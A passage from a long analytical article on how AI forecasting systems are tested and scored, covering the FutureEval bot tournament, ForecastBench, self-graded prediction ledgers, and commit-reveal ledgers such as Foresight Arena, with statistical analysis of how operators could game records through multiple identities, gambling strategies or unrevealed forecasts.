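The system had a filter that discarded articles containing information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues point out that the filter will miss some articles, and that even a working filter can make a system look better than it is. Suppose an article pointed towards the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the article, so the system is never misled by it.

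A live tournament could have tested the claim within months. Metaculus had started one that July.

### How FutureEval works

The tournament, now called FutureEval, is open to anyone who builds a forecasting bot. Each season lasts about four months and has a prize pool of $50,000. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March.

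Bots send their probabilities directly to Metaculus, which keeps the record and counts only the forecast in place when a question closes. A bot's maker therefore can't change an answer after the deadline. Each bot must also post a comment explaining its reasoning.

Makers can skip questions, but bots are ranked by total score, where zero is average, so a skipped question cannot earn points. A bot called futuresearch answered 51 of the 297 scored questions in the spring and finished 41st, although Metaculus notes that it would have been in the top five by average score.

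Makers may improve their bots during the season. The 2024 Metaculus rules forbid them to preview a bot's forecast on an open question and then change the bot because of it, since that would let a person choose the answer. Metaculus can't see what makers run on their own computers, so this rule depends largely on their honesty. Ninety minutes leaves little time to change a bot, but it is long enough for a maker to run it privately ten times and submit the forecast they like best.

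The 2024 rules also allowed only one bot per person or team. For spring 2026, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* page allowed "one prize-eligible bot per user", which limits a maker's prizes but doesn't clearly limit their entries. Bots called Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, apparently both from the forecasting company Preseen, finished second and fifth. Metaculus' general competition rules are stricter and disqualify anyone who enters twice. It would help if the tournament page stated how many extra bots a maker can run and required the maker to list them.

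### Ten bots against ten professionals

Every comparison season, Metaculus also pays professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, to answer about 100 of the same questions. If the bots gave probability b to what happened and the professionals gave it p, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p).

Suppose the bots put an event at 60% and the professionals put it at 75%. The bots score −22 if it happens and +47 if it doesn't. If 75% is the true probability, the bots lose about 5 points on average, so an average score of −5 corresponds to an error of about 15 percentage points on a question like this. A bot can't improve its expected score by exaggerating, because the professionals' forecast is already fixed and the rest of the formula is the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper.

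Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
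| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | No |

(The last interval is a calculation from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.)

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer result has a margin of error of about six points either way, wider than in the spring, so the bots could be modestly behind or ahead. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be chance.

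The earlier seasons are harder to compare with one another. In 2024, all the questions had yes-or-no answers. In 2025, Metaculus added multiple-choice and numerical questions, on which it says the professionals' lead tends to be larger. The new question types may explain part of the bots' apparent decline. Metaculus also changed how it chose the bot team in early 2025.

That choice matters because hundreds of bots enter. Over about 100 questions, a top bot's average score has a standard error of roughly 4 points. If 274 bots were equally good, the luckiest would, on average, finish about 11 points above the mean. A team that Metaculus picked for doing well against the professionals would therefore look better than it was.

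*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes how, in the spring, Metaculus avoided scoring its team of bots on the same questions it had used to choose them. It ranked the bots on the 227 questions that the professionals had not answered and put the top ten in the team. It then tested the team on the 99 questions that both the bots and the professionals had answered and that it could score, much as the Good Judgment Project tested its superforecasters on the following year's questions. If Metaculus had ranked the bots on these shared questions instead, at least two bots outside the overall top ten, Panshul42 and hypotrochoid-bot, would have made the team. The summer score is equally trustworthy if Metaculus used separate questions again.

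Keeping the team size at ten also helps, because an organiser who could pick it after seeing the results could make the bots look nearly equal to the professionals or far behind them. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2 in a sensitivity analysis, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Late news might have helped the bots, but the professionals could also update their forecasts until the question closed.

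Individual professionals still had an edge over the bots. Wilson reports that four of the ten beat every bot in the summer and that six finished in the combined top ten, down from nine in the spring.

Bots had another advantage on numeric questions, which forecasters answer with a probability curve. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers raised their scores by putting narrow spikes on the whole numbers. A program can do this instantly, but a person has to shape the curve on a screen. When Metaculus notices such a question, it changes the format so that everyone chooses among whole numbers.

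### Taking the median of several runs

Many successful bots resample before they answer. In late 2024, Metaculus surveyed makers whose bots had above-average scores, and most took the mean or median of repeated model calls. Metaculus also runs more than 60 bots of its own to compare models. These generally search the news once, ask the model for a forecast five times and submit a combination of the five.

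A model occasionally misreads a question, and taking the median of several runs limits the effect on the score. Suppose five runs give an event probabilities of 70%, 72%, 75%, 78% and 1%, and the event happens. On the logarithmic rule, multiplied by 100 as in FutureEval, the median of 72% scores −33. A run chosen at random would score −117 on average, almost entirely because of the 1%. The mean of the five runs scores −52, because the 1% pulls it down to 59%.

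This is a legitimate use of resampling, like a majority vote under a rule fixed in advance. A maker who read the five forecasts and submitted the one closest to their own opinion would break the rule against human involvement, even with the same number of samples.

Runs of one model share its blind spots, so some bot makers combine different models. Nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring, takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models. It includes xAI's Grok partly because Grok's errors are less like those of the other models.

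### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

A rival test, ForecastBench, produced a similar result using a different method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which no system had done before. AI systems had matched superforecasters in May on the benchmark's other questions, which come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts.

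"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The p-values for the leading systems ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, and a test with too few questions would give similar values even if one side were better. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The superforecasters in the comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical method to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

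Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in whether AI can match them. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the original project found that teamwork and updating improved accuracy. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI matches superforecasters at their best. FutureEval comes closer to testing that claim, since its professionals can talk to one another and answer at the same time as the bots.

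The more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats a good market price will be accurate, and users may not care where the accuracy comes from. But it would be no use on questions that no market covers, where people most need a forecaster.

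ForecastBench also lets teams take part anonymously, and one anonymous system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Anonymity protects companies from embarrassment, but it also lets a team claim a good result and stay anonymous after a bad one.

In the Metaculus Cup, humans and bots compete on about fifty questions each season, though bots cannot win prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and Preseen's bot came third. The summer Cup was still running on 20 August, when a bot called laertes was first with 661 points and the best human was second with 621. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted AI agents in five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings are public.

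The Cup is good evidence that the best bots now rank among strong human forecasters, but it can't show whether bots or humans are better. Luck has a large effect on scores over fifty questions, and the bots and humans at the top of a large leaderboard tend to be ones who were lucky.

### Gambling for first place

Even if a scoring rule rewards honesty on every question, a prize for winning can reward answers that differ from what the forecaster believes. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible.

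Elections make it easy to gamble in a forecasting tournament, because one result affects many questions. Suppose a tournament has 20 yes-or-no questions about next year's policies. Each answer has a 90% chance of being yes if candidate A wins and a 10% chance if candidate B wins, and the candidates are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question, while a gambler assumes that A will win and answers 90% to all of them.

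| Strategy | Expected Brier score if A wins | Expected Brier score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 50% on every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gamble on A: 90% on every question | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Gamble on B: 10% on every question | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

A forecaster who gambles has a much worse average score than an honest one. But against 100 honest rivals, gambling raises the chance of first place from about 1% to about 50%.

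An operator with two bots can have each predict a different winner in a two-candidate election. Whoever wins, one bot will almost certainly beat all the honest entrants, and the operator can advertise that bot without mentioning the other. On an open ledger with no limit on accounts, the operator could cover many more outcomes.

This can happen even if every developer is honest. If many models enter a tournament and some happen to lean towards A and others towards B, the winner will probably be an overconfident model that leaned the right way. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current systems gamble like this, partly because the systems often answer related questions inconsistently. They recommend testing a system over several separate periods, so that no single election decides the ranking.

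FutureEval has some protection because its questions cover many subjects and Metaculus gives less weight to some bot-only questions whose outcomes are likely to be correlated. Each maker can win only one prize, which removes the financial reward for backing both sides, but a maker can still gain publicity by doing so.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues proposed a more radical remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), which is to award the prize by a weighted lottery. With n forecasters, and accuracy scores s between 0 and 1 (such as 1 minus the Brier score), forecaster i wins with probability:

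(1/n) × (1 + sᵢ − the average score of the others)

A forecaster's chance of winning now rises in proportion to their score, so raising the expected score also raises the chance of winning. Against 100 honest rivals, gambling lowers a forecaster's chance from 0.99% to 0.83%.

The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. An entrant whose Brier score is 0.05 better than that of all 100 rivals, a large advantage, wins 1.04% of the time, compared with 0.99% if the winner were chosen at random.

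Witkowski and colleagues therefore offer another version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost always wins the prize, but it can take a great many. If two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.05, the better one wins the prize about 69% of the time after 100 questions, and needs about 1,100 questions to reach 95%.

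This version also guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. The election example breaks that condition, so the gambler would again benefit. Both versions also reward extra entries, because an operator who enters ten identical bots gets ten tickets. A lottery would therefore need a stricter limit on entries than an ordinary ranking does.

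An easier solution is to make first place matter less. Organisers can share the prize money in proportion to scores, publish margins of error and group entrants whose scores are too close to rank. In the spring, none of FutureEval's top ten bots scored clearly better than the rest.

### Can trading profits replace a score?

AI trading firms sometimes offer their profits as proof that their systems can forecast. Paleka and colleagues also recommend live trading as a final test. Its advantages are that the outcomes are in the future, mistakes cost money, and a system that only copies the market price earns nothing.

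In a simple case, a trader's profit is equivalent to a forecasting score. If a market price implies a 60% chance of an event, a trader estimates 75%, and there are no fees, the trader can place 75% of their money on "yes" and 25% on "no". Their money is then multiplied by 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 if the event happens and by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 if it doesn't. The logarithm of that factor, times 100, is FutureEval's head-to-head score against the market. A complete record of such trades would be as informative as a tournament.

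A firm's reported profit is usually much less informative, because the firm chooses which accounts, strategies and dates to include. If it runs 20 independent strategies with no skill, each with an expected return of zero and a standard deviation of 20% a year, the best will gain about 37% on average in a year. The firm can then close the other 19 and present the best one's genuine, audited return.

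Steady profits can also hide a large risk. A trader who buys "yes" at 95 cents on events that are 95% likely has no advantage over the market, but has a 36% chance of winning 20 such bets in a row. Those 20 wins would look like skill, but a Brier score would show that the trader's probabilities were no better than the market's prices.

Even a real and lasting profit may come from something other than forecasting. A firm can earn money by reacting to news seconds before other traders, by exploiting price differences between markets, or by charging a small margin to people who want to trade quickly. These skills don't help a reader estimate how likely a war is.

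Profit can also understate a forecaster's skill, because even a good forecaster makes no money where prices are already right. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* backtest in which an AI system only matched the market at predicting American interest-rate decisions, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Its forecasts could have earned an excellent Brier score and no profit. Markets also cover a narrow range of subjects. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, one of the largest, leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sport.

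A firm that wants its profits to count as evidence could give an independent auditor a list of every account and strategy before trading begins, then publish the results of all of them, including the ones it shuts down. It could keep its forecasts private while they are still worth money and, after the market closes, release each probability with the market price at the time of the forecast. Anyone could then score the system on the same terms as the bots in FutureEval.

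## Public ledgers of predictions, open and sealed

Many forecasters keep a prediction ledger, a dated public list of their predictions. They choose the questions, store the forecasts and calculate the scores themselves, whereas in a tournament the organisers do this. An open ledger shows each prediction as soon as the forecaster makes it, while a sealed ledger shows only a hash of it at first and the prediction itself later.

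### How the State of AI Report grades itself

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the AI industry, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

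A partial is a prediction that was broadly right but failed a specific condition. The choice of scoring rule matters most for the ten predictions from 2025, of which two were hits, five partials and three misses. They score 20% under the strict rule and 45% if partials get half credit.

Half credit encourages forecasters to attach an easy claim to a hard one. One 2025 prediction was that Donald Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order targeting state AI laws, but the forecasters found no such ruling and gave the prediction half credit. If they had made two separate predictions, readers could see that only the easier one came close to being right.

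The authors also graded some predictions too early. They had predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026, and they graded this "partial" before the results of November's elections were known. "Pending" would have been more accurate.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives the wording, verdict and reason for every graded prediction, so readers can check the grades themselves. Some predictions were too vague to grade. In 2018 the report predicted that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion", and a year later it awarded a partial while admitting that the evaluation was unclear. Other predictions had many chances to come true, which resembles best-of-n. In 2025 the report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on "a major leaderboard", which left many leaderboards to choose from, and it counted a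 hit when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on Arena's leaderboard for web development.

In at least three cases, the authors' stated reason for a hit doesn't match the prediction.

| Prediction | Reason for the hit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: small models match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters | A Google model scored 89.53%, against a best score of 90.88% | It fell short, and had about a fifth of the parameters |
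| 2023: an AI-generated song reaches the Billboard top 10 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | One song "already did this" and another reached number 27 in Germany | The first song came out before the prediction, and the German chart wasn't on the list |
| 2023: a large AI company acquires a company making chips for running AI models | OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising money, and large companies were building their own chips | Nobody acquired anything |

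Counting these three as misses would lower the strict success rate from 48% to 43%. The chip prediction also changed after publication. It now reads "acquires or builds" on the scorecard, with a note that the 2024 edition broadened it. A play-money betting market, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, preserves the 2023 wording, which mentions only acquiring. Although the note discloses the change, the change conflicts with the authors' statement that they never edit the original wording.

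The forecasters can also grade themselves strictly. They predicted that a breakthrough by Google would lead to at least five new quantum start-ups, counted about four, and gave themselves partial credit. Forecasters who grade their own predictions have to make many small judgements, and readers can correct for this only if the original wording and the reasons for those judgements are public.

It is also hard to tell whether 48% is good. The authors argue that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. An outside review, DeepLearning.AI's *The Year AI Went Industrial*, offers some support. It said the 2025 predictions mostly seemed like "matters of course", yet only two of the ten became full hits. But the authors never stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

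Some forecasters also produce the estimates they grade themselves against. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concludes that AI was speeding up software research less than AI Futures Project had predicted in its AI 2027 scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its own estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Readers have to trust the group's estimate whether a revision hurts its grade, as this one did, or helps it.

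Someone other than the forecaster can keep the ledger. *The Wire* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, links news stories to numbered claims by other people and keeps archived copies of its sources. Forecasters can't reword or delete their entries there. However, the keeper decides whose claims to include, and could make any forecaster look bad by listing only their worst ones.

### WorldMonitor's withdrawn scorecard

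The website WorldMonitor publishes AI forecasts about geopolitics and the economy, each with a probability. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, its founder, Habib (2026), reported a Brier score of 0.202 on 32 forecasts as of 22 July 2026, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

On 7 October, Habib added a warning that the figures were unreliable. An audit had found that WorldMonitor's scoring software recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them and counted some forecasts more than once. It also scored some forecasts using a later probability than the one first published, although the article had said that forecasts would keep their original probabilities forever.

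When a system corrects a bad forecast, scoring only the later probability makes its record look better than it was. If it lowers 60% to 20% and the event doesn't happen, its squared error is 0.04 instead of 0.36. WorldMonitor stored enough information for an audit to detect this problem, and Habib left the old figures visible beside the correction.

Comparing WorldMonitor's AI with a constant forecast of 50% was also too generous to the AI. According to the withdrawn figures, only about 5 of the 32 events happened, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.15 and easily beaten it.

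Vague wording was an even bigger problem for WorldMonitor than for the State of AI Report. Of 124 forecasts whose deadlines had passed, WorldMonitor voided 92 because the criteria were too unclear to judge. Habib published this number, which many forecasters would have left out. But a ledger keeper who decides what to void after seeing the outcome can remove misses and keep hits. Someone who sees the question but not the forecast or the outcome should make that decision.

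Independent graders make mistakes too. The competition website HeroX told entrants in a forecasting contest that its software had left out the first day's forecast when calculating Brier scores. The error changed most overall scores by 0.01 or less, and HeroX could recalculate them because it had kept the original forecasts.

### Sealed forecasts in Foresight Arena

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a ledger that needs no human grader. It runs on a blockchain, using programs called smart contracts to store and score forecasts. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and works as follows:

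1. An agent, meaning an AI forecasting program, chooses a probability for each question.
2. The agent generates a random 32-byte salt, keeps it secret, and hashes it together with the round number and the probabilities.
3. It posts the hash before a deadline, when the system also records Polymarket's prices.
4. After the deadline, the agent reveals its probabilities and salt. The contract hashes them again and accepts them only if the result matches.
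5. Once Polymarket has settled the questions, the contract reads the outcomes and calculates the scores.

The agent gets a Brier score and an Alpha Score, which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, so an agent that copies the market gets an Alpha Score of zero. If the market price implies a 60% chance, the agent says 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, for an Alpha Score of 0.12.

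As in Bulls-and-Cows, the salt prevents rivals from guessing the sealed predictions. Suppose a rival assumes that an agent uses whole percentages and stays within 10 points of each market price. That leaves 21 possibilities for each of seven questions, or about 1.8 billion combinations. Without a salt, an ordinary computer could hash them all within an hour to find the match. A 32-byte salt has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try.

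A secure commitment has to be hiding and binding, as *ELSA* (2018) explains. Hiding means that nobody can work out the message from the commitment, and binding means that the sender can't later open it as a different message. The salt keeps the message hidden, and the hash function makes the commitment binding because it is practically impossible to find two messages with the same hash.

A forecast written as a long document doesn't need a salt, because nobody could guess every character of it. In the *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025), researchers forecast eruptions of an underwater volcano, publish the hash of each forecast document and release the document later.

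Foresight Arena's hash doesn't include the agent's address (its account on the blockchain), so a rival could post a copy of another agent's hash, wait for that agent to reveal its probabilities and salt, and then reveal the same ones. The rival would get the same score without making a forecast. The paper mentions no check for duplicate hashes. Including the address in the hashed text would prevent this copying, because the hash the contract calculated for the rival wouldn't match the copied one.

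Automatic scoring also depends on clear questions. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* discusses Polymarket's question on whether Nicolás Maduro would win Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner, while the opposition published tallies showing that its candidate had won. A contract that reads Polymarket's answer avoids arithmetic errors, but its scores depend on how Polymarket resolves disputes like this one. The Alpha Score also relies on a curator to record the market prices it uses, though anyone can compare them with Polymarket's data.

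### What a public timestamp proves

Posting a hash to a blockchain gives a forecaster evidence of its date that a private record does not. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper about an AI model that writes database queries, describes hashing the plans for its experiments and storing them in a private repository. It acknowledges that the dates are only the developers' own records, and that some plans first entered the repository together with the results.

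According to *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007), Haber and Stornetta's early timestamping methods relied on a trusted third party to sign the hashes. A service described in *Decentralized Trusted Timestamping using the Crypto Currency Bitcoin* (2015) used Bitcoin's public record instead, so users no longer had to trust one company's timestamps.

OpenTimestamps, which Gracia used for the preregistered study of errors in AI training data, works similarly. The user's computer hashes a file and sends only the hash to several calendar servers. Each server combines hashes from many users into one and writes that into a Bitcoin transaction. The user keeps a small proof file that links the original hash to the transaction. Until a Bitcoin block includes the transaction, the user has to rely on the server's record. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026)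 used three servers and reports that 71 of 76 proofs had reached a block when checked.

As with the plans for that preregistered study, a completed proof shows only that the file existed by a certain time. It doesn't show what the writer knew or how many other files they timestamped.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) illustrates these limits. Gracia has sealed six lists, each containing 20 biomedical topics that Gracia's software predicts will grow quickly, with verdicts due in 2029 and 2030. Five of the lists use a cutoff of 30 June 2025, but Gracia sealed them 14 to 15 months later. The timestamps therefore establish them as forecasts from autumn 2026, and readers have to take Gracia's word that the software used nothing published after June 2025.

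Five lists for one cutoff date also give Gracia five chances of a good result, so Gracia stated in advance that only one of the five, along with the sixth list, tests exactly the program that did well on past data. Gracia also withdrew some earlier versions because they repeated topics, and recorded each withdrawal in a later timestamped index. These indexes are available only under agreement, so the public can confirm that each one existed but cannot count the lists in it.

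### How many forecasts does it take to show skill?

Suppose the market gives an event probability b, the agent gives it p, and the outcome x is 1 or 0. The agent's Alpha Score on that question is:

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p)

Only x is uncertain, so if the event's true probability is q, the score has a standard deviation of 2|b − p|√(q(1 − q)). If the agent differs from the market by 15 percentage points and q = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.15. The average score over n such independent questions has a standard error of 0.15/√n.

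Nechepurenko and Shuvalov want no more than a 5% chance of mistaking an agent with no edge for a skilled one, and an 80% chance of recognising a real edge. Meeting both targets requires an edge of about 2.49 standard errors, so the number of forecasts needed is (2.49 × 0.15/edge)².

| True edge over the market (Brier points) | Forecasts needed | Rounds of seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
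| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of forecasts needed to show it. Fewer are needed if the agent departs less from the market. With a departure of 10 points instead of 15, about 620 forecasts would be enough to show an edge of 0.01. Questions with related outcomes, such as several about one election, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, so the real requirement is often higher.

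Many published tests are much too small to show an edge of this size. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test of an AI forecaster on 64 markets. The forecaster's developers agreed that this was too few to distinguish it from the market. By the same formula, a test with 64 questions would reliably detect only an edge of about 0.047 or more. The best systems can also be very close to one another. In *WorldCup Arena* (Wang et al., 2026), leading models forecast the 2026 football World Cup as it happened. The margins stayed narrow, and the middle of the ranking kept changing.

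Foresight Arena's published results are simulated, although the paper's introduction describes them as coming from a live system. Leaderboard names such as "claude-opus-4-5" and "gpt-5-2" are placeholders for invented agents, so their scores are not evidence about the real models. In the simulation, three agents had useful information about the true probabilities and beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005. After about 350 forecasts each, none of these leads was statistically significant. The paper promises live results in a later version, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

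### One operator with twenty identities

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that an agent's record "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". This is largely true of the forecasts revealed under one address, because a buyer can download them all and recalculate the scores. It isn't true of the person or company behind the address, who can have others.

Foresight Arena is open to anyone with a cryptographic key, which a computer can create in a fraction of a second for free. A server run by the project submits agents' forecasts and pays the blockchain fees. It accepts one commitment and one reveal per agent per round. The paper describes this limit as "Sybil resistance" (protection against one operator posing as many), but it does little to stop such an operator, because someone with 20 keys counts as 20 agents.

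If none of the 20 identities has an edge over the market and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks skilled on a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A researcher who tries 20 analyses has the same chance of a false positive. With 59 identities, the chance rises to 95%. The operator can then show people only the winner, like the stockbroker who wrote to 1,024 strangers.

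Under the scoring rule, an identity that departs at random from a correct market price will lose on average. The operator can keep the losses tiny by departing only a tenth of a percentage point from the price. Each identity then still has nearly a 5% chance of passing the test, but after 350 forecasts a winner's lead might be only 0.0001. Larger departures can produce a larger lead, but they also increase the average loss.

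The table shows the luckiest identity's expected lead if the operator chooses the most favourable size of departure. It assumes that the questions are independent and that the market correctly prices each one at 50%.

| Forecasts per identity | Luckiest of 20 | Luckiest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| 350 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 1,400 | 0.0006 | 0.0019 |

A lead of 0.02 over 50 forecasts is weak evidence, since an operator with 20 unskilled identities could come close to it by luck. The same lead over 350 forecasts would be hard to produce this way even with 1,000 identities. Readers should consider the size of the lead and the length of the record, as well as whether the lead is statistically significant. They should be more cautious when many questions depend on one event, such as an election, because gambling then succeeds more often.

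An operator with 20 identities might also be able to sell the luckiest one, because Foresight Arena represents each identity as a type of blockchain token that owners can normally transfer. The buyer could then use that identity's record to advertise a different model.

### Forecasts that nobody reveals

An agent can also hide bad forecasts without opening a second identity, by posting a hash and never revealing the forecast behind it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for this, and the contract can score only revealed forecasts. Hiding helps when some markets settle or their prices move sharply before the reveal deadline, because the operator can then see which forecasts are turning out badly.

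An agent reveals all its probabilities for a round together, so it can hide a bad round but not a single bad forecast. Hiding bad rounds could still make its record look much better. Suppose an agent with no edge departs from the market by 15 points on each of seven even-odds questions, and learns all the outcomes before it has to reveal its forecasts. If it hides every losing round, the rounds it reveals will show an average lead of about 0.05, more than twice the smallest edge that the paper's 50 planned rounds could reliably detect.

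The unopened hashes stay on the blockchain, so a reader can count them. A leaderboard could automatically show how many of its commitments each agent has revealed. It could also give an unrevealed forecast the worst possible score, which would remove any benefit from hiding it. This would penalize an honest agent whose salt was lost in a computer failure, but an operator can keep a copy on a backup machine.

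A financial penalty is another option. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a system in which people and programs audit AI reasoning and vote by commit-reveal. Auditors who commit a vote and don't reveal it lose their deposit for that round. The deposit must exceed what the auditor could gain by withholding the vote. Foresight Arena lists deposits only as possible future work.

Fixing the number of forecasts at the start also helps, because readers will notice if one goes missing. In August 2026, Gracia sealed a register of six estimates of when particular research topics had begun to grow. Gracia later opened five that came one to seven years before the topics received an official label in a medical database, and declared the sixth a loss.

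### Comparing the remedies for multiple identities

Each remedy makes a dishonest operator do something different, and each has a cost for honest forecasters.

| Remedy | What an operator with 20 identities must do | Cost to an honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Find other people or companies to hold the accounts | Proving who they are |
| Refundable deposit | Lock up 20 deposits | Locking up one |
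| Non-refundable fee | Pay 20 fees | Paying one |
| Advance list of all identities | Leave some off the list | Almost nothing |
| Correction for the number of identities | Understate the number | Making more forecasts |

Verified identity deals with the problem most directly. An organiser can check a passport or company registration and allow one account per person or firm. A company could still use employees or subsidiaries, but recruiting 20 of them is harder than creating 20 keys and leaves witnesses. However, somebody has to check and store the documents, which defeats the purpose of a ledger designed to work without a trusted organiser.

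Deposits are easier to automate. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes requiring a deposit from everyone who evaluates AI models, as a financial barrier to holding several identities. But a refundable deposit costs only the interest the money would have earned. At 5% interest, an operator who deposits $1,000 for each of 20 identities loses about $1,000 a year. This might stop a hobbyist but not a company hoping to win a large contract.

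In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study contests in which anyone can submit an improvement to a shared piece of work, such as a faster program. Using the records of a recent contest, they calculate that one winner could have received $9,600 instead of $6,000 by submitting under two names and taking both first and second prize. When scores are exact, organizers can prevent this by paying entrants for the amount of improvement instead of their rank, because splitting the work between names then earns nothing extra.

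Noise in forecasting scores makes the problem harder. Zanolini and Le prove that if errors are independent and normally distributed, any rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back must also pay something, on average, for useless changes. They therefore propose charging for every submission, with a fee at least as large as the average amount a submission would earn by luck.

Suppose that a record on a forecasting ledger wins its owner a $100,000 contract if it passes a 5% test. Each unskilled identity can then expect to gain $5,000 by luck, and a $5,000 fee would remove that expected profit. Many honest forecasters couldn't afford the fee, and organisers would rarely know what a good reputation is worth. The method also assumes a limit on the noise. Zanolini and Le identify this assumption as the method's weak point because entrants can influence how noisy their own results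 are. Forecasters can do this too, by choosing how far to depart from the market.

An operator could instead publish a list of all its addresses before the first round and promise to report every result, much as medical researchers register a trial. This would cost much less and give honest operators a way to distinguish themselves, but nobody can prove that a list is complete. A buyer could add a penalty for hiding identities by having the seller state in the contract that it has no undisclosed ones.

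Software can look for accounts that seem to share an operator. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) groups blockchain accounts by similarities in their activity, such as the timing of transactions. It would be difficult to tell this way which forecasting agents share an operator. Two strangers might look like one operator if they run the same model with Foresight Arena's free software. An operator could also make 20 agents look unrelated by using different models and schedules.

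Readers who know the number of identities can correct for it with a stricter test. For 20 identities, they can divide the 5% threshold by 20 and require 0.25%, which brings the chance of at least one false success back to about 5%. With the paper's other assumptions unchanged, the number of forecasts needed to detect an edge of 0.02 rises from 348 to about 750 for 20 identities and about 1,260 for 1,000. Because this number grows slowly, a reader who doesn't know how many identities there are can assume a very large number and still recognise a skilled forecaster with a long enough record.

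Gracia made a similar correction for methods instead of identities. While developing the topic detector on past data, Gracia catalogued the methods tried, kept each method's rankings fixed, shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and recorded the best method's score each time. The highest score from any shuffle was 47 successes out of 120, against 85 for the chosen detector. A single random list averaged about 27, so using only that as the baseline would have exaggerated how surprising the detector's result was. The correction works only if the catalogue includes every method tried.

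A buyer who can't find out how many identities or methods an operator tried can still test the best account on new questions, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters. An account that was merely lucky has no more than about a 5% chance of passing a 5% test on new questions, however many others the operator discarded. But the buyer has to wait for several hundred more questions to settle, and needs some assurance that the operator hasn't replaced the model behind the account.

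## Proving which model run produced an answer

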